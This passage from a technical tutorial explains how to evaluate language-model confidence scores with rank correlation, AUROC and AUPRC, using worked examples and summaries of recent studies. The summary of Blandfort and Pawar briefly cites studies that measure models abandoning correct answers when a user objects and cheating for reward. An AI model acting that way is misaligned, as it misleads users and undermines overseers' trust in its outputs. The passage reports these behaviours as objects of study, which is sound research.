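| 50% | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| 70% | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| 90% | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| 95% | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 99% | 0.17 | 0.10 |

A model that is right 90% of the time and ranks every right answer above every wrong one has a $\rho$ of 0.52. A model that is right half the time has the same $\rho$ if it misorders one in five pairs of a right and a wrong answer. A low $\rho$ therefore doesn't always mean poor discrimination, and when two models differ in accuracy, the one with the higher $\rho$ can be worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

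The ceiling exists because correlation is symmetric. Perfectly ranked confidence scores determine which answers are right, but the labels do not determine the scores, because many different scores share the label 1. *Assessing Monotone Dependence* (Walz, Eberl and Gneiting, 2025) points out that no symmetric measure can equal 1 in every case where one variable perfectly predicts the order of the other. It proposes an asymmetric version of Spearman correlation, which divides the covariance of the two sets of ranks by the variance of the outcome's ranks alone. For right-or-wrong labels, this equals $2A-1$ at any accuracy, which is 0.583 for the ten answers.

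Papers also define Spearman's $\rho$ differently when there are ties, which matters here because a 0/1 label is almost all ties. The formula above applies to the usual definition, Pearson's $r$ on average ranks. Walz and colleagues start from a version that omits the usual division by the standard deviations and would give 0.42 for the ten answers. *Connecting population-level AUC and latent scale-invariant $R^2$ via Semiparametric Gaussian Copula* (2019) also derives a linear relation between $\rho$ and AUROC, but under its definition random scores do not give a $\rho$ of zero, so its formula is not interchangeable with the one above.

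The maximum $\rho$ is also below 1 for targets with more than two levels. If a share $f_k$ of cases falls into category $k$ and no confidence scores are tied, the maximum in a large sample is $\sqrt{1 - \sum_k f_k^3}$. This is about 0.97 for four equally common categories, but it can be much lower when the categories are uneven.

Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, report this kind of limit next to each correlation. They gave seven models 100 two-option decisions, most of which have no correct answer. They sorted each recommendation into one of four categories, according to whether it survived repetition, rewording and changes of context, and correlated the category with the model's verbalized confidence. For gpt-4.1-nano, $\rho$ was 0.227 and the highest attainable value was 0.630. Because 78 of the 100 recommendations fell in the lowest category, $\rho$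 could not have exceeded about 0.72 even without ties in the confidence scores, and those ties lowered the maximum to 0.630. Across the seven models, the observed values ran from 0.219 to 0.641 and the attainable maxima from 0.630 to 0.957. The correlations reached 31% to 68% of their maxima, so ties alone do not explain the weak agreement.

Dividing a rank correlation by its attainable maximum makes sense when the correctness label has several categories. When the label is just right or wrong and no scores are tied, the result is $2A-1$, where $A$ is the AUROC, so an evaluator may as well report AUROC.

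### Narrow ranges of confidence

Many models state nearly the same confidence for every answer. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) gives an example of correlation in that case. Lee gave six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness, by writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The models had to match each text to its writer's age and gender and state a confidence from 0 to 100 for each match. Lee ran the task with four versions of the prompt and computed Pearson's $r$ for each model over all four, using 201 to 396 matches per model.

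In the table below, the accuracy figures combine the reported results for the four prompts, and the last column follows from the two-group formula:

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | SD of confidence | r | Mean confidence when right minus when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | about 87% | 67.7 | 7.0 | +0.119 | +2.5 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | about 73% | 88.3 | 5.7 | −0.143 | −1.8 |
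| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 68% | 62.4 | 12.6 | −0.015 | −0.4 |
| Grok 4.5 | about 34% | 73.3 | 8.0 | −0.207 | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | about 29% | 84.6 | 7.6 | −0.273 | −4.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 | about 22% | 88.0 | 5.2 | +0.015 | +0.2 |

Only Claude Fable 5 had a clearly positive correlation, and it was small ($r = 0.12$). If its Spearman coefficient were also 0.12, its AUROC would be about 0.60. The model was underconfident by about 20 points, which $r$ does not measure. Grok 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more confident on average when they were wrong. Lee concludes that stated confidence is a far better indicator of which model gave the answer than of whether the answer is right.

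DeepSeek V4's scores had a standard deviation of only 5.2 points. Lee argues that a model whose confidence is nearly constant cannot show a strong correlation, but this is strictly true only if the confidence is exactly constant, when $r$ is undefined because the formula divides by zero. Shrinking the differences between all the scores by the same factor does not change Pearson's $r$. Suppose a model gave six right answers a confidence of 0.99 and four wrong ones 0.95. The standard deviation would be only two percentage points, but $r$ would be exactly 1. The model would also be very overconfident, with a mean confidence of 97% and an accuracy of 60%.

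A narrow range of confidence scores makes a signal easier to lose. If a model rounds to the nearest five points, or its scores vary by a few points for reasons unrelated to correctness, a two-point difference between right and wrong answers can disappear. But Lee's figures suggest that spread was not the main problem. GPT-5.6 Sol had by far the widest spread and a correlation near zero, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had a narrow spread and a stronger, negative correlation.

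Lee's p-values, including 0.032 for Claude Fable 5, treat each match as independent. But the three matches in a session aren't independent, because one wrong label forces another, and Lee warns that the correlations should be interpreted with this in mind. All the matches also use the same three texts, so a model that is slightly more confident about one text, and happens to get it right, would show a positive correlation without any general ability to judge its own answers. Differences between prompts can have a similar effect. Claude Fable 5's accuracy fell from 94% to 69% when the prompt mentioned a community college, so if its confidence also fell, that alone would raise the pooled $r$.

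Confidence was even more concentrated in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), where an average of about 92% of the stated scores were at the top of the scale. AUROC still ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, because the few lower scores went to wrong answers somewhat more often than to right ones. But according to the paper, a deployed system cannot act on a signal that is the same for 97% of inputs.

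Selecting answers by confidence also narrows the range, and this tends to weaken the correlation. If a system shows only answers with a confidence of at least 0.70, six of the ten answers in the example remain, five right and one wrong. Among those six, $r$ is −0.16 instead of 0.534, and AUROC falls from 0.792 to 0.40. Both drop because the clearest differences in the full set were between confident and doubtful answers, and the selection removes the doubtful ones. Six answers are too few for the exact values to matter, but the same loss occurs in large samples when evaluators test only the answers a system showed.

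### Graded targets

Correlation is more informative when the target can take many values. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a classification of measures for uncertainty scores, lists Pearson and Spearman under continuous targets, separately from measures of how well scores rank right answers before wrong ones. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) likewise uses AUROC and ECE for right-or-wrong labels and Spearman for numerical uncertainty targets in its experiments.

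AUROC needs two classes, so using it with a graded target requires a cut-off. Suppose a model attempts each of five questions ten times and states one confidence per question:

| Question | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Share of attempts right | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

If a question counts as "known" when at least half the attempts are right, AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. With the same model and scores, AUROC is 1 if the cut-off is 65% and 0.75 if it is 80%. Pearson's $r$ is 0.79 and Spearman's $\rho$ is 0.80, and neither uses a cut-off.

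Walz and colleagues prove that if no two target values are equal, Spearman's $\rho$, rescaled to $(\rho+1)/2$, is a weighted average of the AUROCs for every possible cut-off. Cut-offs near the middle get the most weight. The five questions allow four cut-offs, with AUROCs of 1, 0.83, 1 and 0.75 from the lowest cut-off to the highest. The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, so the average is 0.90, which equals $(\rho+1)/2$ for a $\rho$ of 0.80.

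Text quality is a common graded target. Automatic scores such as BLEU and ROUGE measure how many word sequences a text shares with a reference, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. Ielanskyi and colleagues note that these scores need a threshold before they can serve as correctness labels. *Uncertainty in Language Models* (2024) found that different thresholds led to inconsistent results for AUPRC and a related measure of selective answering. Walz and colleagues reanalysed data from that study without a threshold, for 180 combinations of model, question set, uncertainty score and text-similarity score.

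Even translation studies often reduce quality to right or wrong. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026) used translations in which annotators had marked minor and major errors. It tested confidence token by token and counted every token inside a marked passage as wrong, regardless of severity. These binary labels make it possible to compute AUROC, but they treat a slightly awkward word the same as a serious mistranslation. The study used correlation only to compare verbalized confidence with the model's token probabilities and their entropy, and found little or no correlation.

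Sarfati and colleagues also use Spearman correlation where neither quantity is a label. They removed single news articles from forecasting prompts and measured how far the model's stated probability moved. Over 1,303 such tests, this shift correlated at only 0.215 with how much the written reasoning changed. In a larger set of 1,792 tests, some of which inserted a misleading article instead, the shift correlated at 0.565 with the change in an internal probe's estimate.

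### Models trained to predict their own accuracy

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to estimate, before answering a multiple-choice question, how likely they were to get it right. They used a graded target, the probability that the model gave to the correct option. This suits the task better than a single right-or-wrong result, because a model that picks the correct option 60% of the time should ideally predict 0.6.

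Before training, the models' verbalized confidence had an average correlation of 0.04 with this probability on test questions. After training, the average was 0.73. Part of the improvement may come from a change in method, since the estimates after training came from a probe on the models' internal activations instead of from their verbal answers. The authors regard verbalized confidence as the natural baseline because an untrained probe would produce arbitrary numbers.

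Confidence can correlate strongly with accuracy and still have large errors on the questions that matter most. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, $r$ was 0.81, but a plot of confidence against accuracy was U-shaped. Confidence was high where the model reliably chose the correct option, lower where its answers varied, and high again on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. The trained estimates correlated more strongly with output consistency (0.94), which measures how strongly the model favours one option, right or wrong. On arithmetic questions, they correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

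Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how far the test questions were from the training data. The arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, so the models could learn how well they did on such problems. The medical test questions covered new topics, and there the models seemed to rely on how consistent their own answers were. Models trained on arithmetic switched to tracking consistency when tested on medicine or general science, which supports this explanation. The comparison depends on Pearson's $r$, which Yax and colleagues chose because they wanted to know which of the two relationships was closer to a straight line. Spearman's $\rho$ does not measure this.

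### Noise in the target

When evaluators estimate a graded target from samples, noise in the estimate limits the correlation. Suppose a model's true accuracy varies between questions with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Ten attempts per question add sampling noise with an average variance of 0.021. Even if the model's confidence equaled its true accuracy on every question, $r$ would be only $0.2/\sqrt{0.04 + 0.021} = 0.81$. With 100 attempts per question, the limit rises to 0.97. Yax and colleagues avoid this noise by reading the option probabilities directly.

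*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) estimates such a limit for every result. The paper tests whether models can predict their own behaviour, such as how often they abandon a correct answer when a user objects. For each of nine evaluations, it measures how often the behaviour occurs under various conditions, for example in different school and university subjects, and correlates these rates with the model's predictions. It leaves out cases in which the measured rates are too noisy or too uniform to rank meaningfully.

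Models that received only a description of the situation predicted their own rates with an average $r$ of 0.04. Showing them the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but giving them the same information and asking about AI agents in general, rather than themselves, gave 0.28. Noise in the measured rates explains part of the shortfall from 1, but not most of it, because the median correlation with the exact questions was 27% of the maximum that the noise allowed.

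Some models gave the same prediction for every condition. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would abandon a correct answer 0% of the time in every subject, so its $r$ was undefined. Blandfort and Pawar count such cases as zero in their main averages, since a constant prediction gives no useful ordering, but leave them out of some secondary comparisons. This choice affects the average, so a paper needs to state which rule it follows.

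Blandfort and Pawar's conclusions did not change when they used Spearman instead of Pearson. The two coefficients differed more in a side comparison that correlated models' predictions about themselves with their predictions about a generic AI agent, question by question. Pearson's $r$ was 0.70 and Spearman's $\rho$ 0.48 on a test of demographic bias, and they were 0.26 and 0.09 on a test of cheating for reward. Blandfort and Pawar attribute part of the difference to the many predictions of exactly zero. If most pairs are zero on both sides and the rest are large, the distance between the two clusters can produce a high $r$ even if the order among the large pairs is almost random. Many zeros may also make $\rho$ misleading on its own, because they generally narrow its attainable range to less than −1 to 1 (*Spearman's rho for zero-inflated count data*, 2025).

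Comparing two confidence methods on the same questions requires a test that accounts for both correlations using the same correctness labels. Statisticians have usually applied tests designed for Pearson's $r$ to Spearman's $\rho$. In simulations by Walz and colleagues, that approach found differences between equally good predictors more often than it should, even with 5,000 cases. Their test, which extends the DeLong method for AUROC, had the correct false positive rate with as few as 50 cases.

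### Correlation over bins and groups

Some evaluations first average confidence and correctness over groups of answers, and then correlate the averages. This usually gives a much higher $r$, because averaging removes the scatter of individual answers within each group. The ten-answer example, sorted by confidence, shows how quickly $r$ rises:

| Grouping | Points | r |
|---|---|---|
| Single answers | 10 | 0.534 |
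| Pairs of neighbours | 5 | 0.800 |
| Top half and bottom half | 2 | 1.000 |

With two groups, $r$ is 1 or −1 unless the groups have equal confidence or equal accuracy, because a straight line passes through any two points.

Large samples do not solve the problem. Suppose a model answers 5,000 questions and uses five confidence levels equally often:

| Confidence | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
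| Accuracy | 50% | 52% | 54% | 56% | 58% |

The five points lie exactly on a line, so $r$ over the bins is 1. Over individual answers, $r$ is only 0.057, and AUROC is 0.53, barely better than chance. The model is also very overconfident, with an ECE of 0.26 and an accuracy of only 58% when its confidence is 100%. Because there are 5,000 answers, even a correlation of 0.057 is statistically significant (p < 0.001). A perfect $r$ over bins or a small p-value therefore doesn't show that the scores are useful for individual answers.

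Correlating group averages is legitimate when the question is about the groups. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, studied what models mean by phrases such as "I think". For 13 models and 11 data sets, they measured how consistent a model's sampled responses were with the sentences in which it used each phrase, and averaged this per phrase and data set. They correlated these averages with the model's accuracy across data sets. The correlations ranged from 0.07 for Gemini-3.1-Pro to 0.70 for Qwen3-0.6B. A high correlation means that the confidence behind a phrase is higher on easier data sets, but not that the phrase helps a reader tell right answers from wrong ones within a data set.

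Liu and Cohan use Fisher's transformation to average the correlations for different phrases. They convert each $r$ to $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$, take the mean, and convert the result back. Correlations of 0.2 and 0.9 have an ordinary mean of 0.55 but a Fisher mean of 0.68, because differences near 1 are larger on the transformed scale. The same transformation gives approximate confidence intervals. For a single phrase with an $r$ of 0.60 over 11 data sets, the 95% interval runs from 0.00 to 0.88. Averaging over phrases narrows the interval less than averaging independent results would, because all the phrases share the same data sets.

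The correlation between groups can have the opposite sign to the correlation within a group. Across Lee's six models, mean confidence and accuracy have an $r$ of about −0.50, so the more confident models tended to be less accurate. Among Claude Fable 5's answers, however, the more confident ones were slightly more likely to be right.

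## How AUPRC is computed and which mistakes it weighs most

AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which describes how well a ranking puts the members of one class first. Researchers in information retrieval use the curve to test whether a search lists relevant documents before irrelevant ones. When evaluators use it to check a model's confidence, they rank the model's answers and choose either the correct answers or the errors as the class to find.

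### Precision and recall

Suppose someone who wants right answers collects a model's answers in order of confidence, starting with the most confident. Precision is the share of the collected answers that are right. Recall is the share of all the right answers that have been collected, which is the true positive rate on the ROC curve.

To find errors, we instead collect answers starting with the least confident. Precision is then the share of collected answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of all errors that have been collected. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) uses these definitions to test how well 46 uncertainty scores identify false or unsupported responses.

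For the ten-answer example, the two searches go as follows:

| Answers collected | Right answers, from the top: precision | Recall | Errors, from the bottom: precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/1 | 1/6 | 1/1 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 2/2 | 2/6 | 2/2 | 2/4 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 2/6 | 2/3 | 2/4 |
| 4 | 3/4 | 3/6 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 5 | 4/5 | 4/6 | 3/5 | 3/4 |
| 6 | 5/6 | 5/6 | 3/6 | 3/4 |
| 7 | 5/7 | 5/6 | 3/7 | 3/4 |
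| 8 | 6/8 | 6/6 | 4/8 | 4/4 |
| 9 | 6/9 | 6/6 | 4/9 | 4/4 |
| 10 | 6/10 | 6/6 | 4/10 | 4/4 |

The precision-recall curve plots precision (vertical axis) against recall (horizontal axis). Unlike the ROC curve, it zigzags. With right answers as the positive class, adding answer 3, which is wrong, lowers precision from 1 to 2/3 and leaves recall at 2/6. Adding answer 4, which is right, raises both. Once all ten answers are included, precision equals the base rate, which is 0.60 for right answers and 0.40 for errors. A perfect ranking would keep precision at 1 until recall reached 1.

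### Average precision

The usual estimate of the area is average precision. With $P_k$ and $R_k$ for precision and recall after $k$ answers, and $R_0 = 0$, it is

$$\mathrm{AP} = \sum_{k} (R_k - R_{k-1})\,P_k.$$

*Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) uses this version, as implemented in the Python library scikit-learn. Recall rises only when the collector adds a member of the class, and always by the same amount. If no scores are tied, average precision is therefore the mean of the precision values at the members of the class. For the ten answers, this gives

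$$\text{AUPRC for correct answers} = \tfrac{1}{6}\left(1 + 1 + \tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{4}{5} + \tfrac{5}{6} + \tfrac{6}{8}\right) = 0.856,$$

$$\text{AUPRC for errors} = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(1 + 1 + \tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{4}{8}\right) = 0.813.$$

Some evaluators connect the points with straight lines instead, which can overestimate the area.

In a large sample, random scores have an AUPRC close to the base rate. In a very small sample, their average precision tends to be higher, because a lucky first pick has a precision of 1. Over all possible orders of the ten answers, the mean is 0.69 for correct answers and 0.53 for errors. The example's ranking is better than random by both measures, but by less than a comparison with the base rates of 0.60 and 0.40 would suggest.

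### Right answers or errors

AUPRC depends on whether right answers or errors are the positive class, while AUROC is the same either way as long as the evaluator also reverses the scores. An evaluator using AUPRC therefore has to choose the class and report the choice. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) makes this point and gives results for both classes. To make errors the positive class, it multiplies every score by −1 and labels the errors as positive. Both steps are necessary. Relabeling the ten answers without reversing the scores would give an AUPRC of 0.338 instead of 0.813.

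Papers differ in which class they treat as positive. *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, uses correct responses. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) uses incorrect tool calls, which are requests a model sends to other software. *SteerConf* (2025) reports both versions, as PR-P (correct) and PR-N (incorrect). *STEP* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calls them AUPR-C and AUPR-E.

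Some papers don't say which class is positive, so the reader has to infer it. *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores the individual steps of a model's reasoning. It describes AUPRC as especially important because wrong steps are rare, but doesn't name the positive class in its description of the measure. That emphasis on wrong steps suggests they are the positive class, but the results suggest correct steps are. For the model Phi-4-reasoning on school mathematics problems, one set of scores had an AUROC of 0.525 and an AUPRC of 0.696. Scores that are nearly random should have an AUPRC near the positive class's base rate. When Liu and colleagues discarded the 20% of predictions with the lowest confidence, 69% of the rest were right, so the base rate was probably about 0.7 for right steps and 0.3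 for wrong ones. The same check works for any paper that includes a nearly random baseline.

### How each area counts false positives

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, express both areas in terms of the false positive rate. With right answers as the class to be found, their Theorem 1 is

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_t\big[\mathrm{FPR}(t)\big],$$

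$$\mathrm{AUPRC} = 1 - P(y=0)\;\mathbb{E}_t\!\left[\frac{\mathrm{FPR}(t)}{P(c \ge t)}\right].$$

The threshold $t$ is the confidence score of a right answer, and $\mathbb{E}_t$ is the average over all right answers. $\mathrm{FPR}(t)$ is the share of wrong answers whose confidence is at least $t$, and $P(c \ge t)$ is the share of all answers whose confidence is at least $t$. $P(y=0)$ is the share of answers that are wrong, which is fixed once the model has answered. For AUPRC for errors, right and wrong answers are swapped, and answers are ranked from lowest confidence to highest.

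The AUROC formula is equivalent to the earlier pair count because the average of $\mathrm{FPR}(t)$ over right answers is the share of misranked pairs.

The AUPRC formula comes from the definition of precision. If we keep only the answers with confidence of at least $t$, we keep $n\,P(c \ge t)$ of the $n$ answers, and $n\,P(y=0)\,\mathrm{FPR}(t)$ of those are wrong. The precision at $t$ is 1 minus the fraction of kept answers that are wrong. Average precision is the mean of this precision over the right answers, with $t$ set to each one's confidence.

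For the six right answers in the example, the terms are:

| Right answer | Confidence | False positive rate | Share of all answers collected | Rate divided by share | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.625 | 0.750 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.800 |
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.417 | 0.833 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.625 | 0.750 |
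| Mean | | 0.208 | | 0.361 | 0.856 |

AUROC is $1 - 0.208 = 0.792$, and AUPRC for correct answers is $1 - 0.4 \times 0.361 = 0.856$. Answers 4 and 8 show the difference between the measures most clearly. The false positive rate is twice as high at answer 8 as at answer 4, so answer 8 lowers AUROC twice as much. But the collection is also twice as large at answer 8, so precision is the same at both answers (one wrong among the first four, two among the first eight), and they lower AUPRC equally.

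### Repairing one pair

The smallest possible improvement to a ranking is to swap two neighbours that are in the wrong order, such as a wrong answer directly above a right one when right answers should come first. The swap raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking. It raises AUPRC more when the pair is nearer the top, according to McDermott and colleagues' Theorem 2.

The ten-answer example has exactly two such pairs, answers 3 and 4 and answers 7 and 8:

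| | AUROC | AUPRC for correct answers | AUPRC for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 0.792 | 0.856 | 0.813 |
| After swapping the answers at 0.90 and 0.85 | 0.833 | 0.897 | 0.830 |
| After swapping the answers at 0.60 and 0.50 | 0.833 | 0.873 | 0.875 |

Correcting the order of the pair near the top raises AUPRC for correct answers more than correcting the pair at 0.60 and 0.50 does. The reverse is true of AUPRC for errors, because it ranks answers from the lowest confidence up, so the answers at 0.50 and 0.60 come third and fourth.

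For average precision, the exact gain is easy to calculate. Suppose the misranked pair is at positions $k$ and $k+1$, counted from where the search starts, and $m$ members of the class come before it. The swap moves one member of the class up a place, so its precision rises from $(m+1)/(k+1)$ to $(m+1)/k$. No other member's precision changes. If the class has $n_+$ members, average precision rises by

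$$\frac{1}{n_+}\cdot\frac{m+1}{k(k+1)}.$$

This is $\tfrac{1}{6} \times \tfrac{3}{12} = 0.042$ for the answers at 0.90 and 0.85, and $\tfrac{1}{6} \times \tfrac{6}{56} = 0.018$ for those at 0.60 and 0.50.

The formula also shows that Theorem 2 has exceptions. The gain shrinks as $k$ grows, but a larger $m$ can more than offset this. In the order W W W W R R R R W R (R = right, W = wrong), repairing the pair at positions 4 and 5 raises AUPRC for correct answers by 0.0100, while repairing the pair at 9 and 10 raises it by 0.0111. The theorem's proof accounts for the change in the number of false positives after a repair, but does not account for the change in the share of answers collected.

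Such exceptions occur only if precision is higher further down the ranking, as it is here because the first four answers are all wrong. They can occur even when AUROC is high. Adding 100 wrong answers below these ten would raise AUROC from 0.16 to 0.96 without changing either gain. In most useful rankings, though, precision is highest near the top, and the theorem's conclusion holds there.

### Acting on the top or reviewing the bottom

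AUPRC for correct answers suits someone who acts only on the most confident answers, such as a company that sends them to customers without checking them. Only the swap at 0.90 and 0.85 improves the top three answers.

AUPRC for errors suits someone who can review only the least confident answers. In the original order, the three least confident answers include two of the four errors. Swapping the answers at 0.60 and 0.50 puts a third error among those three, while swapping those at 0.90 and 0.85 leaves the count at two.

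McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC when false positives are much worse than missed positives, as when a laboratory can test only a few candidate drugs. They recommend AUROC for early cancer screening, where missing a case is the greater danger, and for comparing models when nobody knows how people will use them, since there is then no reason to prioritize fixing some mistakes over others.

Their screening example gives a reason to be cautious about using AUPRC for errors with confidence scores. A reviewer is most likely to miss confident errors, such as answer 3, which is wrong with a confidence of 0.90. Moving that answer one place earlier in the review order raises AUPRC for errors by only 0.018, but AUPRC for correct answers by 0.042. If confident errors are the main worry, AUPRC for correct answers can be the more sensitive measure.

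If the number of answers that people can review is known, precision or recall at that number is a more direct measure than the area under a curve. *B-CARE* (Sabbaghan and Caragea, 2026) reports recall for errors at a fixed workload, which is the share of errors that reviewers would catch by checking the riskiest 10%, 20% or 30% of predictions. The task is to decide whether a text supports something, opposes it or takes no clear position. A second language model rates the evidence for each position without seeing the prediction, and a prediction is risky if another position is rated as having stronger evidence.

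Across 12 combinations of data set and model, this method had a mean AUPRC of 0.524 for detecting errors. Reviewing the riskiest 20% of predictions would catch 41% of the errors, compared with 20% for a random selection. Ranking predictions by the original model's highest class probability gave an AUPRC of 0.500 and would catch 37% of the errors.

Two weaker methods in the same comparison illustrate why the workload matters:

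| Risk score | AUPRC for errors | Errors caught in riskiest 10% | Errors caught in riskiest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's judgment of its own prediction | 0.429 | 16.6% | 44.4% |
| Disagreement among repeated predictions | 0.353 | 16.8% | 36.9% |

Self-judgment has a clearly higher AUPRC, but someone who can check only 10% of the predictions would do about equally well with either method. Self-judgment does better when more predictions are checked. AUPRC gives more weight than AUROC to the predictions checked first, but it still covers the whole ranking.

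### When the areas can disagree

AUROC and AUPRC can rank two methods differently only if the methods' curves cross. Davis and Goadrich (2006) prove in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* that one curve dominates another in ROC space exactly when it dominates in precision-recall space. A curve dominates another if it is at least as high everywhere. The theorem requires both methods to have the same numbers of positive and negative examples, which is always true when they score the same answers.

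The proof compares the two methods at the same recall, where both have found the same number of right answers. The method with fewer wrong answers at that recall has a lower false positive rate and a higher precision, so it is better there on both the ROC and precision-recall graphs.

Dominance also carries over to AUPRC for errors. Treating errors as the positive class and ranking answers from the lowest confidence up reflects both ROC curves across the diagonal from top left to bottom right, which does not change which curve dominates. So if no scores are tied, a method whose curve dominates is at least as good on AUROC and on AUPRC for both correct answers and errors, and the curves must cross if these areas rank two methods differently. With tied scores, the areas can sometimes rank the methods differently even if the curves do not cross, depending on how the evaluator fills in the curve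 between points.

AUROC and AUPRC can disagree widely about which method is better. Davis and Goadrich compare two methods on 20 positive and 2,000 negative examples. The first has an AUROC of 0.813 and an AUPRC of 0.514, while the second has a higher AUROC, 0.875, but an AUPRC of only 0.038. The first method ranks more than half of the positives at the very top. Beam notes that when the two areas disagree, AUPRC favours the method that does better at low false positive rates.

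Crossing curves can also have equal AUROCs, as with the second model introduced earlier, which has the order R R R R W W R W R W:

| | AUROC | AUPRC for correct answers | AUPRC for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-answer example | 0.792 | 0.856 | 0.813 |
| Second model | 0.792 | 0.897 | 0.733 |

AUPRC for correct answers favours the second model, and AUPRC for errors favours the original.

Yu and colleagues' experiments contain similar disagreements on real questions. They had each model write out its reasoning once and applied every confidence method to the same answers, so the dominance theorem applies. After each step of the reasoning, they measured how much probability the model gave to each answer option. One method, CoVo-Con, is the share of steps at which the model's final answer was already the most probable option. Another, Con-temp, averages the probability of the final answer over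 all steps and gives later steps more weight. For Llama-3-8B, the results on a reading test (Belebele) and a test of everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) were:

| Test | Method | AUROC | AUPRC for correct answers | AUPRC for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | CoVo-Con | 0.873 | 0.984 | 0.690 |
| Belebele | Con-temp | 0.919 | 0.986 | 0.673 |
| CommonsenseQA | CoVo-Con | 0.773 | 0.916 | 0.663 |
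| CommonsenseQA | Con-temp | 0.817 | 0.912 | 0.674 |

Con-temp has a higher AUROC than CoVo-Con on both Belebele and CommonsenseQA, but CoVo-Con has the higher AUPRC for errors on Belebele and for correct answers on CommonsenseQA. Yu and colleagues recommend Con-temp overall, while noting that other methods sometimes score better on individual measures.

These disagreements are small, and the Belebele result for Llama-3-8B depends on only about 95 errors. Qwen2.5-7B, the other model tested, gave a similar result on Belebele, with an AUPRC for errors of 0.498 for CoVo-Con and 0.465 for Con-temp. That makes chance a less likely explanation, but ties may still contribute. The reasoning usually had fewer than ten steps, so CoVo-Con can take only a few values and many answers must share the same score.

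## Class imbalance and whether AUPRC handles it better

Class imbalance, where one class is much more common than the other, is normal in confidence evaluation because a strong model gets most questions right. Many researchers recommend AUPRC over AUROC for such data. McDermott and colleagues argue that this advice is wrong as a general rule, and that the choice depends on which ranking mistakes matter most to the user.

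### The same ranking with fewer errors

Replacing each right answer in the ten-answer example with ten copies gives 64 answers, 60 right and 4 wrong. Accuracy rises from 60% to 93.75%, but the confidence scores within each class keep the same distribution. The measures change as follows:

| Measure | Ten answers | 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.792 | 0.792 |
| Pearson's r | 0.534 | 0.336 |
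| Spearman's ρ | 0.497 | 0.247 |
| AUPRC for errors (base rate) | 0.813 (0.40) | 0.580 (0.0625) |
| AUPRC for correct answers (base rate) | 0.856 (0.60) | 0.982 (0.9375) |
| Brier score | 0.183 | 0.085 |
| ECE, five bins | 0.199 | 0.177 |

AUROC stays the same because the number of right-wrong pairs grows from 24 to 240 and the number in the correct order grows from 19 to 190.

Pearson's $r$ falls even though mean confidence is still 0.248 higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The formula multiplies that gap by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is accuracy, and this factor drops from 0.490 to 0.242. The formula also divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which falls from 0.228 to 0.179 and offsets part of the drop. Spearman's $\rho$ halves because its maximum possible value halves, from 0.85 to about 0.42.

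The Brier score improves because right answers, most of which have small squared differences, now make up most of the data. But the model's confidence scores now do worse than a constant confidence equal to the accuracy, which would score 0.059. With ten answers, they did better than the constant, at 0.183 against 0.24. The model has also gone from overconfident to underconfident, with a mean confidence of 78% and an accuracy of 94%.

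AUPRC changes because precision depends on the base rate. Suppose a reviewer looks for errors, starting with the least confident answers. If $\pi$ is the share of all answers that are wrong, then at any point in the search

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{\text{share of errors collected}}{\text{share of right answers collected}}.$$

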